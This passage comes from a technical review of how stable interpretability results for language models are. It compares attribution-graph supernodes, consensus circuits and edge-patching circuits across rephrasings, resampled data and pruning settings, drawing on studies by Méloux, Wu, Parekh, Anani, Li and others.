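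Some changes of supernode are also legitimate. Of the 148 features that Dallas and Oakland share, 119 keep the same supernode, 25 move to the matching one (for example, from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)"), and only four move to an unrelated one. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the name-matching software mishandles literary names such as "Anna Karenina", which may explain the high rate of unrelated supernodes for books.

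Cluster stability depends on both membership and grouping. Multiplying the two averages for US capitals (0.465 × 0.766) suggests that about 36% of the features found in either graph appear in both and stay in the same supernode. For books, the figure is about 15%.

### Why consistent features can give an inconsistent set

Single features look much more stable than the sets of features. Birardi and Paulo report that a feature's activation pattern is consistent across phrasings, with a stability score above 0.90 in every domain. Its strongest token matches across phrasings 85% to 98% of the time, and that token's type (function word or content word) matches 93% to 99% of the time.

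A feature can fire equally strongly under two phrasings but appear in only one graph, because it must also influence the output enough to survive pruning. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on "Texas" under both phrasings. Under the first, its path to the answer has a strength of 0.02, so it contributes 0.2. Under the second, the attention heads copy less from that token, so the strength falls to 0.005 and the contribution falls to 0.05. If pruning removes everything below 0.1, the feature appears only in the first graph.

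A feature can also drop out of the graph even if the feature itself hasn't changed. Pruning keeps the most influential features until they account for a fixed share of the total influence, so a rewording that adds several strong features can push weak ones below the cutoff.

The agreement rates probably leave out features that appear in only one of the two graphs, since a feature's strongest token can be compared only when both graphs contain the feature. A supernode called "Texas" can therefore appear under every phrasing, and contain only features that respond to Texas, even though many of those features change between phrasings.

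All these results come from one small model. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about an early version of the pipeline, reports medium confidence for short factual prompts in this model and low confidence for larger models or long chains of reasoning.

### Human and automatic groupings of the same graph

Two annotators could also group the same graph differently. Patel and colleagues tested their grouping method against human annotations of 15 public graphs, using Gemma-2-2B with transcoders that each cover one layer. A language model, GPT-5 mini, first describes each feature based on the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then forms supernodes from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges or drops supernodes.

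They scored each grouping with two tests. In the feature test, described earlier, a language model must pick the one group member from ten candidates. In the text test, it must find the five texts out of ten that activate a group member. Guessing would score 10% on the feature test and 50% on the text test.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
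| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Automatic, all features, without revision | 250.1 | 11.1 | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic supernodes are as interpretable as the human-made ones on the text test and more interpretable on the feature test. Part of that advantage is probably because the method groups features by their descriptions and the feature test also uses descriptions.

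Groupings can be equally interpretable and still have different members. The full automatic version groups about 208 features per graph and the human annotators about 34, so even if every human choice were among the 208, the Jaccard index would be only about 0.16. Similarly, the revision step removes about 43 features and nearly three supernodes per graph but changes each score by only about one percentage point. Both tests score one grouping at a time, and several different groupings can score well.

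Birardi and Paulo found something similar when they amplified Texas features to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin. This worked for 38 of the 49 other states with the human-made supernodes, 40 with their automatic groups, and none with random features. Their grouping of the Dallas graph has 458 features and the human one has just over 20, so the overlap can be at most about 0.05. Both versions used the automatic groups to suppress the original state, so the experiment compares only the Texas groups.

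The same kind of supernode recurs much more reliably than its exact members do. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but the pipeline missed them, and in one they were absent. This is good evidence that the model usually represents the intermediate place. But a supernode for Texas and one for France need not share any features, so the result doesn't show whether the Texas supernode would keep the same members if the question were reworded.

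### A shared core across prompts about one concept

An attribution graph can also explain an internal quantity instead of a token. Palit and colleagues built graphs to explain the score of a linear probe. A linear probe is a direction in activation space trained to separate, for example, toxic texts from harmless ones. Its score is the dot product of that direction with the residual stream. They built graphs for 100 prompts on each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

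The graphs differed considerably from prompt to prompt, but Palit and colleagues argue that they share a core set of features. They trained a regression to predict each prompt's score from which features its graph contained. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Two toxicity features in the first layer, which respond to insults and slurs, each appeared in the graphs of about half the prompts.

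This core is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because choosing predictive features favours common ones. A feature that appears in only one or two graphs can hardly become a strong predictor. The method would also miss a core that never changes, because features that appear in every graph cannot explain differences between prompts. For truthfulness, three of the informative features each appeared in only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts.

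Features may also recur because the prompts resemble one another. One sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts, but it fired almost equally on positive and negative texts. The texts were all film reviews, and Palit and colleagues conclude that the feature reflects the type of text rather than its sentiment.

They also compared graphs for the same prompt with the probe placed at successive layers. From about layers 8 to 12 on, graphs from adjacent layers had a Jaccard index of around 0.9. Much of this agreement is expected, because a graph that ends at layer 13 can contain nearly all the earlier features of one that ends at layer 12. The mean overlap between graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, the two concepts they consider closest in meaning, stayed below 0.07 at every combination of layers. Graphs for different concepts are therefore easy to tell apart, even if graphs for one concept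 vary.

### Changing the pruning threshold

The pruning threshold can change a graph as much as the prompt does. Patel and colleagues kept about 585 features per graph with a threshold of 0.7 and only 40 to 80 with 0.4, though on different sets of prompts. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, deals with this by pruning the same graph many times:

1. Compute the full attribution graph for one prompt.
2. Prune it under B different settings, each with one threshold for nodes and one for edges.
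3. Give each edge a stability score, the fraction of the B pruned graphs that contain it.
4. Keep the edges with a score of 1, which form the consensus circuit.

An edge that survives 20 of 25 settings, for example, scores 0.8 and is excluded from the consensus. Parekh measures the consensus's influence retained, which is the influence that reaches the output through the kept edges divided by the influence in the full graph. In the ICML 2026 version of *CIRCUS*, the consensus is 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs and retains 86% of the influence.

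An earlier version instead reports a consensus about 40 times smaller that retains 78%, from a run with three settings that kept 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The consensus had 625 edges and the union 25,478, so the three graphs must have been nested, each inside the next. The consensus is then just the most heavily pruned graph, which a researcher could have obtained with one setting. Parekh also checked that the consensus retained at least as much influence as the weakest single graph. It did on all 20 prompts, but this check cannot fail when the graphs are nested.

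Keeping only the 625 most influential edges of the union gave a more informative comparison. These edges retained 73%, compared with 78% for the consensus. The difference could be because the strongest edges, chosen individually, may not form complete paths to the output.

The method is more useful when the settings are not nested. Parekh also used a grid of 25 settings, combining five node thresholds with five edge thresholds. A low node threshold with a high edge threshold keeps few features but nearly all the connections between them, while a high node threshold with a low edge threshold keeps more features but drops more of their weak connections. Neither graph necessarily contains the other, so the consensus can differ from every individual graph.

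Parekh used activation patching to test whether the consensus matters to the original model. The test sets a random half of the model's slots to zero, where a slot is one layer at one token position. It then restores some slots to their normal values and measures how far the correct token's logit recovers. Restoring the slots where consensus features are located produced a larger recovery than restoring the same number of other slots, matched by layer and type of position (p = 0.0004). This supports the consensus as a guide to where important computation happens, but the evidence is less specific about features and edges because each slot holds the activity of many features.

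A stability score of 1 means only that an edge survived every threshold tried on one graph. The pruned graphs all come from a single attribution run on a single prompt, so an edge with this score for one phrasing could be absent from the full graph for another. The ICML version reports that the consensus had an advantage on 94% of prompts in Gemma and 95% in Llama, but each prompt has its own graph and its own consensus, so these results don't show that the same edges recur across prompts. Anani and colleagues vary the examples instead of the thresholds, so their guarantee covers changes in the examples.

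A researcher could extend Parekh's score to rewording by counting how many phrasings an edge appears in, as well as how many thresholds it survives. Each node in these graphs is a feature at a particular token position, and rewording moves the tokens, so the researcher would have to ignore position or decide which words in the two phrasings correspond.

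## Circuits recomputed on resampled data, with other settings and in other templates

An attribution graph explains one prompt. To explain how a model performs a whole task, researchers usually score the model's parts on many prompts, average the scores and keep the top parts as the task's circuit. Averaging reduces the influence of any single prompt, but the circuits still vary. Méloux and colleagues found a mean Jaccard index of 0.56 between circuits computed for the same task from resampled prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that some sentence patterns for one grammatical task have circuits with almost no overlap. Both groups build circuits from edges, the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. These results matter for functional clusters because a part that drops out of the circuit also drops out of its cluster.

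### Patching one edge at a time

Activation patching measures what a unit contributes by giving it the activation it has on a second prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Sara". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In the corrupted prompt, a third name, say "Anna", takes the place of the second "Lisa", so nothing shows whether Lisa or Sara gets the drink. Let M be the logit of "Sara" minus the logit of "Lisa". The researcher records the activations on both prompts, then runs the clean prompt again while holding one unit at its corrupted value a′ instead of its clean value a. The unit's effect is

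M(a) − M(a′)

If M is 4 on the clean prompt and falls to 1, the effect is 3.

Patching an edge is more selective. Each head or MLP block reads the residual stream, which is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts. A researcher can therefore corrupt one term of the sum for one reader and leave it clean for all the others. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 edges by Anani and colleagues' count, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, with the same first-order approximation as before:

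EAP score = (a − a′) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the earlier part's output as the later part reads it, and the gradient comes from the clean prompt.

A gradient at one point can be far from the average gradient between the two prompts. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps, by blending their token vectors, and averages the gradients along the way:

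EAP-IG score = (a − a′) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂M(xₖ)/∂a

where xₖ is the blend at step k. In the earlier example M = a², with a = 2 and a′ = 0, the gradient at the clean end is 4, so EAP gives a score of 8. The average gradient along the path is 2, so with enough steps EAP-IG gives 4, which is the true effect.

After averaging each edge's scores over all prompts, the researcher selects the edges with the largest absolute averages and removes any that do not connect to the rest. Méloux and colleagues start with 30 edges and add more, up to 2,000, until a path connects the input to the output.

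### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues used IOI and two other tasks. In Greater-Than, the prompt says that something lasted from, for example, 1142 to "11", and the model must complete the second year so that it is later than the first. In subject-verb agreement, the prompt is a noun phrase such as "The workers", and the model must supply a verb that agrees with it. They tested GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of it.

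Méloux and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways. First, they made a series of bootstrap datasets, each the same size as the original dataset and drawn from it at random with replacement. Each one repeats some of the original examples and leaves out about 37% of them. They found a circuit for each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs. Second, they generated entirely new datasets for each task. Third, they replaced prompts with paraphrases. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each task and model.

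| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
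| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Of the eight bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement is above 0.7. The circuit for that task usually has a single edge, and comparing two single-edge circuits can only give an index of 1 or 0. Without this result, the bootstrap mean is 0.50.

The mean for paraphrases covers only five rows because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On those rows, the mean is 0.43 for bootstrapping and 0.75 for new datasets. Paraphrasing therefore looks no more disruptive than drawing new examples, and bootstrapping looks much more disruptive than either.

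The poor bootstrap result is odd because bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing new samples, so it should disturb an average about as much as a new dataset of the same size does. A likely explanation is that the columns use different prompts. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues had a ready-made dataset from one earlier study and a generator from another, and they probably bootstrapped the first and drew new datasets from the second. The circuit error (how often the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's) supports this explanation. For Llama on IOI, it is 0.66 under bootstrapping but only 0.15 with new datasets. If the prompts do differ, the table cannot show whether resampling is more disruptive than paraphrasing.

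The bootstrap index also varies widely around its mean. For Llama on IOI, the mean is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so some pairs of circuits are nearly the same and others nearly disjoint. In GPT-2 small, the values bunch around several levels. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the method returns one of a few distinct circuits, which resembles the "jumping" that von Luxburg describes in clustering.

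### Why the averages move

The effect of an edge differs from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small by dividing the standard deviation of each edge's score by its mean. The ratio was consistently higher for EAP than for exact patching. Exact patching has no measurement error, so the variation in its scores reflects real differences in how much the model uses an edge on different prompts. EAP's approximation adds further variation.

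Averaging over n independent prompts divides the ratio by √n. With 100 prompts, a ratio of 0.5 would leave an uncertainty of about 5% in the average, and a ratio of 1 would leave 10%. Any edge whose average is that close to the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit when the sample changes. If the ratio doubles, a researcher needs four times as many prompts to get the same uncertainty.

### Changed settings and very small circuits

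Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the scoring method, the way of combining an edge's scores (sum or median), and the value that replaces an activation. This value was either the activation on the corrupted prompt or an average activation, computed overall or for each token position. One EAP-IG variant blends internal activations instead of inputs, and a simplified method, "clean-corrupted", uses only the two ends of the path.

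For each task, Méloux and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with the median circuit. The next table shows the comparison for Llama Instruct. Each cell gives the number of edges in the circuit, the number it shares with the median circuit, and the Jaccard index of the two. The shared counts follow from the sizes and indices they report.

| Scoring | Combination | Replacement | Greater-Than | IOI |
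|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 / 15 / 0.417 | 3 / 2 / 0.286 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 17 / 4 / 0.098 | 12 / 2 / 0.125 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 10 / 3 / 0.086 | 6 / 6 / 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average | 28 / 28 / 1.000 | 7 / 2 / 0.182 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average by position | 33 / 14 / 0.298 | 6 / 6 / 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 16 / 16 / 0.571 | 7 / 2 / 0.182 |
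| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Corrupted | 16 / 13 / 0.419 | 9 / 1 / 0.071 |

The lowest index is 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI. These are real differences, but the circuits have only 3 to 33 edges, so a few edges change the index greatly. The 0.071 comes from two circuits, of six and nine edges, that share one edge. If they shared three, the index would be 0.25.

Differences in circuit size explain other low values. On Greater-Than, the 16-edge circuit in the sixth row lies entirely inside the 28-edge median circuit, but their index is only 0.571. In the base Llama model on IOI, one setting returned a 448-edge circuit that contains all seven edges of the median circuit, but their index is only 0.016.

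On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits differ from the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, even though some pairs share few edges. This could be non-identifiability. But on IOI, the five circuits that use corrupted activations all differ from the model on 69% of prompts, whether they have three edges or twelve, so they explain little. Such small circuits probably leave the output close to what the corrupted prompt would produce, which makes the error about the same whichever edges they contain. If so, the disagreement between them is better evidence about the search, which can stop as soon as it finds a path, than about the model's mechanism.

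In another test on GPT-2 small, random noise in the token vectors replaced the corrupted prompt. More noise generally lowered the overlap between circuits and raised their error. Above a noise amplitude of 0.5, however, the circuits became more stable but performed poorly. High overlap is therefore informative only when the circuits also reproduce the model's behaviour.

### A score that follows the activation

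Wu and colleagues trace part of the resampling problem to the EAP-IG formula. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, so every step along the path has the same weight. But an activation may hardly move during one step and move a lot during the next. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

CEAP score = Σₖ ∂M(xₖ)/∂a · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

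They prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly. Their counterexample has two branches and, in effect, three steps:

| Branch | Change in activation per step | Gradient per step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |

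Branch A moves most during the second step, when its movement has no effect on the output. EAP-IG counts that movement anyway and puts A ahead of B. CEAP gives each branch exactly its true effect. (Wu and colleagues print both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which does not change their order.)

The proof covers only the simplest case, because branches interact in a real network. Wu and colleagues consider correct ranking in that simplest case a minimum requirement for a score. They also point out that no score computed along this path can be fully accurate once the researcher patches the excluded edges, because patching changes the path.

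The resampling test of CEAP and EAP-IG used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 for each task, and compared the four resulting circuits in pairs. The comparisons were made separately for each sentence template, at many circuit sizes, in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much, but they did not consistently reproduce the models' behaviour better. The tests did not include the Llama models, which had the lowest overlaps in Méloux and colleagues' study.

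### Different circuits for different templates

A better score cannot remove variation that comes from the model. To look for it, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from one task in a mixture of templates and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. They chose the circuit size by unfaithfulness. If Q is the change in M between the corrupted and clean prompts, this is

unfaithfulness = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(full model)|

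A value of 0 means that the circuit reproduces the whole change. In most cases, the average was below 0.2 at the circuit size used.

On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A second comparison, which ranked all edges by score without a cutoff, showed the same two groups. The overlap within groups suggests that circuits from single prompts are not mostly noise, since noise would also make circuits within a group differ.

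The templates differ in wording and in where the noun that decides the verb appears. They include "The [noun] next to the [nouns]", "The [nouns] that the [noun]" and "The [noun] [verb] and", with singular and plural versions. In some, that noun is the last word, so its grammatical number is already available where the model makes its prediction. In others, attention heads must carry the number forward from an earlier word. This difference could explain much of the split, though Wu and colleagues do not test it.

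One closely examined pair of prompts fits this explanation. The deciding noun comes early in "The senators like to watch television shows and" and last in "The teachers the parent". The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 of them (a Jaccard index of 0.126). That is about ten times as many as expected by chance, but applying the first prompt's circuit to the second still had the opposite of the intended effect.

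The division is less sharp on the other tasks. For Greater-Than, a "template" in this study is only a decade, such as the 1310s, and the circuits change gradually from one decade to the next. IOI has seven sentence patterns, each with the two names in either order. Wu and colleagues again found that the circuits depend on the template, but in GPT-2 small even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, had an average unfaithfulness of at least 0.2.

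Wu and colleagues cite *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, in which Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also found template dependence, using a method other than CEAP. Franco and colleagues propose finding circuits for templates instead of whole tasks. Wu and colleagues see the dependence as a shortcoming of the models, which use several algorithms where a person would need only one. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in unlimited ways.

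The agreement result doesn't require so strong a conclusion. The 30 agreement templates form two groups, so two circuits might cover most of them. The number of groups matters more than the number of templates, and nobody knows how fast it grows as researchers add phrasings. A different circuit also doesn't always mean a redundant algorithm. If the noun that determines the verb is in a different place, the model has to find it differently, even if the rule for choosing the verb is the same.

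When researchers test an existing circuit on new prompts, a very high unfaithfulness score on one prompt is weak evidence that the prompt needs a different circuit. One agreement prompt had an unfaithfulness of about 20, although most prompts with the same template had low values. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually occur when Q for the full model is close to zero. For example, if the full model's Q is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20 even though the two differ by only 0.2.

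### Sparse training

If separate circuits are a form of redundancy, a model with fewer connections might have to merge them. Wu and colleagues tested this on small coding models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had trained with most weights fixed at zero for *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in a Python program. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges, so two random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.03.

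Among the sparse models, as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other task. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more. A model with so few weights may have to use the same ones for many purposes, which would raise the overlap index even if its algorithms stayed separate.

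The comparison with ordinary, dense models is even less favourable, and does not suggest that sparse training makes circuits independent of the template. Of the dense and sparse models closest in test loss, the dense model had an overlap between templates of 0.37 on the quotation task and the sparse model 0.31. Both had an overlap of 0.39 on the other task. Limiting the number of active units as well as weights reduced the overlap further on the quotation task, to between 0.21 and 0.26.

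### Why rephrasing looks mild in one study and severe in the other

Méloux and colleagues report a mean index of 0.80 for paraphrases, while Wu and colleagues report almost no overlap between some templates. These results are compatible, mainly because Méloux and colleagues average over a dataset before comparing circuits, while Wu and colleagues compare circuits from single prompts.

Suppose a task has two templates, A and B. Template A uses ten edges that each score 1 on A prompts and 0 on B prompts, and template B uses ten other edges with the reverse scores. In any dataset with equal numbers of A and B prompts, all 20 edges average 0.5. A researcher who keeps the top 20 edges by average score will get the same circuit from every such dataset, with an overlap index of 1, even though each prompt uses only half of the circuit. If the researcher instead finds a separate circuit for each prompt,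 the index will be 0 for every pair of an A prompt and a B prompt.

Wu and colleagues note that earlier studies, including Méloux and colleagues', usually average over prompts from several templates. Paraphrasing such a dataset can leave its mix of sentence structures much the same, in which case the average would hardly change. It would change more if each dataset used a single structure that the others didn't.

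The prompts differ as well. The near-zero overlap comes from the subject-verb agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues left out of their paraphrasing test. Their agreement prompts all have the form "The [noun]", which is only one of the structures that Wu and colleagues use. A paraphrase of an IOI sentence can keep the names and the act of giving in the same order, whereas the agreement templates move the noun that determines the verb form to another part of the sentence. The circuits also differ in size, since Méloux and colleagues often compare a few dozen edges or fewer and Wu and colleagues compare hundreds or thousands.

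Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from averaging and how much from the prompts. A direct test would average within each template and compare the averages between templates. On the agreement task, this would probably still show two groups, since circuits within a template are already similar. The outcome for IOI is harder to predict.

Researchers who want to name functional clusters should check single prompts before averaging, because a cluster from an averaged circuit may contain parts that never work together on any one prompt. Resampling the same mixture of prompts will not reveal this.

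### What random deletion guarantees

Anani and colleagues try to obtain a stable circuit by keeping only the parts that survive random deletion of examples. As described earlier, they run an existing method on many random subsets of the data and let the runs vote. The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r examples, and each run deletes every example with probability p. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all the changed examples. What remains is then the same as it would have been without the change, and so is the circuit. The change can therefore shift an edge's probability of inclusion by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge with a probability above τ still has a majority if

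τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

which gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

In the earlier example, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, five changes can lower the probability by at most 0.41, so it stays above 0.54. A sixth change could take it below 0.5.

Anani and colleagues' proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same, although they claim that the certified circuit does too. An edge whose probability falls from 0.96 to 0.55 still has a majority, but it no longer passes the threshold of 0.95, so rerunning the whole procedure on the changed data would mark it as undecided and leave it out.

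For image models, Anani and colleagues mostly use settings in which the guarantee covers a single change. For GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task, it covers 9 changes on IOI and 50 on Greater-Than. Covering 50 changes requires deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and would leave 37% of runs with none. An edge could pass the 90% threshold used here only if it counted as present in most of these empty runs, or if the procedure redrew them, and the theorem does not allow for redrawing. The guarantee for 9 changes is easier to interpret because runs keep about five prompts on average and are almost never empty.

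Certification seems to remove edges that the model can do without. On IOI, EAP-IG circuits needed 30% of GPT-2 small's edges to answer every test prompt correctly, while certified circuits needed 12.9%. This suggests that much of an ordinary circuit consists of unnecessary edges whose inclusion depends on the sample.

Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are stable across random seeds. They ran the procedure 40 times on each of 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and found a mean overlap of 0.973, with even the ten least stable classes above 0.95. But every run used the same images and the same trained model, and the seed determined only which images the procedure deleted. With 1,000 deletions per run, the votes hardly vary, so only neurons very close to the threshold can cross it. The underlying method ranks neurons by their average relevance and has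 no random component, so without the deletions it would return the same circuit every time. The 0.973 measures how little randomness the procedure adds and is not comparable with the instability Méloux and colleagues found by resampling data.

A more informative test compared circuits found on ImageNet with circuits found on other image collections that show objects in unusual settings or with blur. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on a collection of objects outside ImageNet's standard categories, where both kinds varied greatly from class to class.

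The guarantee does not cover a new template, because rewriting all 100 prompts counts as 100 changes. Anani and colleagues added distracting clauses to the IOI prompts while keeping the circuits they had found on the original wording. The certified circuit then needed 48.7% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy, up from 12.9%. On a harder version of IOI, the share rose from 12.5% to 29.7%, and accuracy fell from 100% to 91%. On Greater-Than, about 1% of the edges were enough with either wording.

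## Whole components recur across examples of a task but single neurons do not

Averaging scores over a whole task hides differences between its prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead found a separate circuit for every example and checked which units recurred. Attention heads and MLP blocks recurred often, but many of them also appeared in circuits for unrelated tasks. Few single neurons recurred, but ablating those few usually hurt performance most on the task they came from. A useful functional cluster would need to be consistent across examples and specific to its task.

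### One circuit per example

Li and Subramani tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions.

They took 1,000 examples of each task, scored every unit on each example and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the units and once with MLP neurons. Both times they compared two scoring methods. EAP-IG averages gradients between a corrupted and a clean prompt, and RelP simplifies the model's nonlinear steps before taking the gradient. A task's circuit is the set of units that appear in at least half of its 1,000 example circuits.

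Their reuse score is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If S is the task circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for example i,

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose four examples have the circuits {A,B,C,D}, {A,B,C,E}, {A,B,F,G} and {A,C,H,I}. Only A, B and C appear in at least half of them. They make up 3/4 of the first two circuits and 2/4 of the last two, so reuse is 0.625.

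Across tasks and models, the median reuse for components was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons it was 3.9% and 4.5%.

Even 4% reuse is far above chance. If each example's top 10% were a random draw, a neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A neuron must appear in 500 to enter the task circuit, so the task circuit would almost certainly be empty and reuse would be zero. Any neurons that score highly on all text can't explain most of the recurrence, because with EAP-IG the Addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B has 916 neurons and shares an average of 51 with another task's circuit.

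Reuse can also be low when a small core of neurons recurs in every example. If each circuit has 20,000 neurons, and the same 100 account for most of the circuit's effect on the output in every example while the rest vary, reuse is only 0.5%.

The 50% threshold can also exclude neurons that recur. If a task has three equally common mechanisms, neurons that serve only one of them appear in about a third of the circuits and miss the threshold. Tasks may well combine mechanisms in this way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task reproduced the model's behaviour on other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

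Addition may be an extreme case. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that models answer arithmetic questions with many "heuristic" neurons, each responding to a particular pattern in the problem and slightly raising the logit of the right answer. The researchers could assign 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator to such heuristics. Different sums match different patterns, so few of these neurons would be important for half of all sums.

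### Why components recur so often

Component reuse is high partly because circuits can include most of a model's small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit has 24 components. With EAP-IG, an average of 23.7 of the 24 components in an Addition circuit are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. In Llama-3.2-3B, an Addition circuit has 70 components and includes practically all of the model's 28 MLP blocks, which alone accounts for a reuse of about 40%.

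Reuse can be high even when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani also tracked reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model with public checkpoints. For this analysis they used a stricter task circuit, limited to components that appear in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67%, and then declined. Accuracy on Addition, ARC and CopyColors stayed near chance for most of the first training stage, which lasted about 4 trillion tokens. The early circuits must therefore consist largely of components that score highly whatever the model is doing.

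### Damage to a circuit's own task and to other tasks

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits. They call the result the specificity gap. If accuracy on a task drops 60 percentage points after zeroing its own circuit and an average of 25 points after zeroing the others, the gap is 35 points.

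They also ablated random control sets of the same size as each circuit. Their necessity score is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of the control, divided by the model's original accuracy. The table gives the median for reuse and the mean for the other measures. For the last row, they replaced each ablated activation with an average value instead of zero.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
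|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with average values, points | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The few neurons that recur are clearly important, since ablating them removes about half of the original accuracy beyond what the control ablation removes. By contrast, RelP's component circuits recur often, but ablating them does little more damage than ablating random components. That difference of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

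The near-zero gap for EAP-IG components is weaker evidence than it looks. When a circuit contains nearly every MLP block, ablating it disables much of the model. Accuracy can then fall to zero or to chance whichever task the circuit came from, which leaves no gap to measure. In an earlier version of the study, which used plain EAP, Llama-3.2-3B lost 99% on Addition when the Addition circuit was ablated and an average of 99% when another task's circuit was ablated. The control has a similar problem, because any other set with as many MLP blocks must overlap the circuit.

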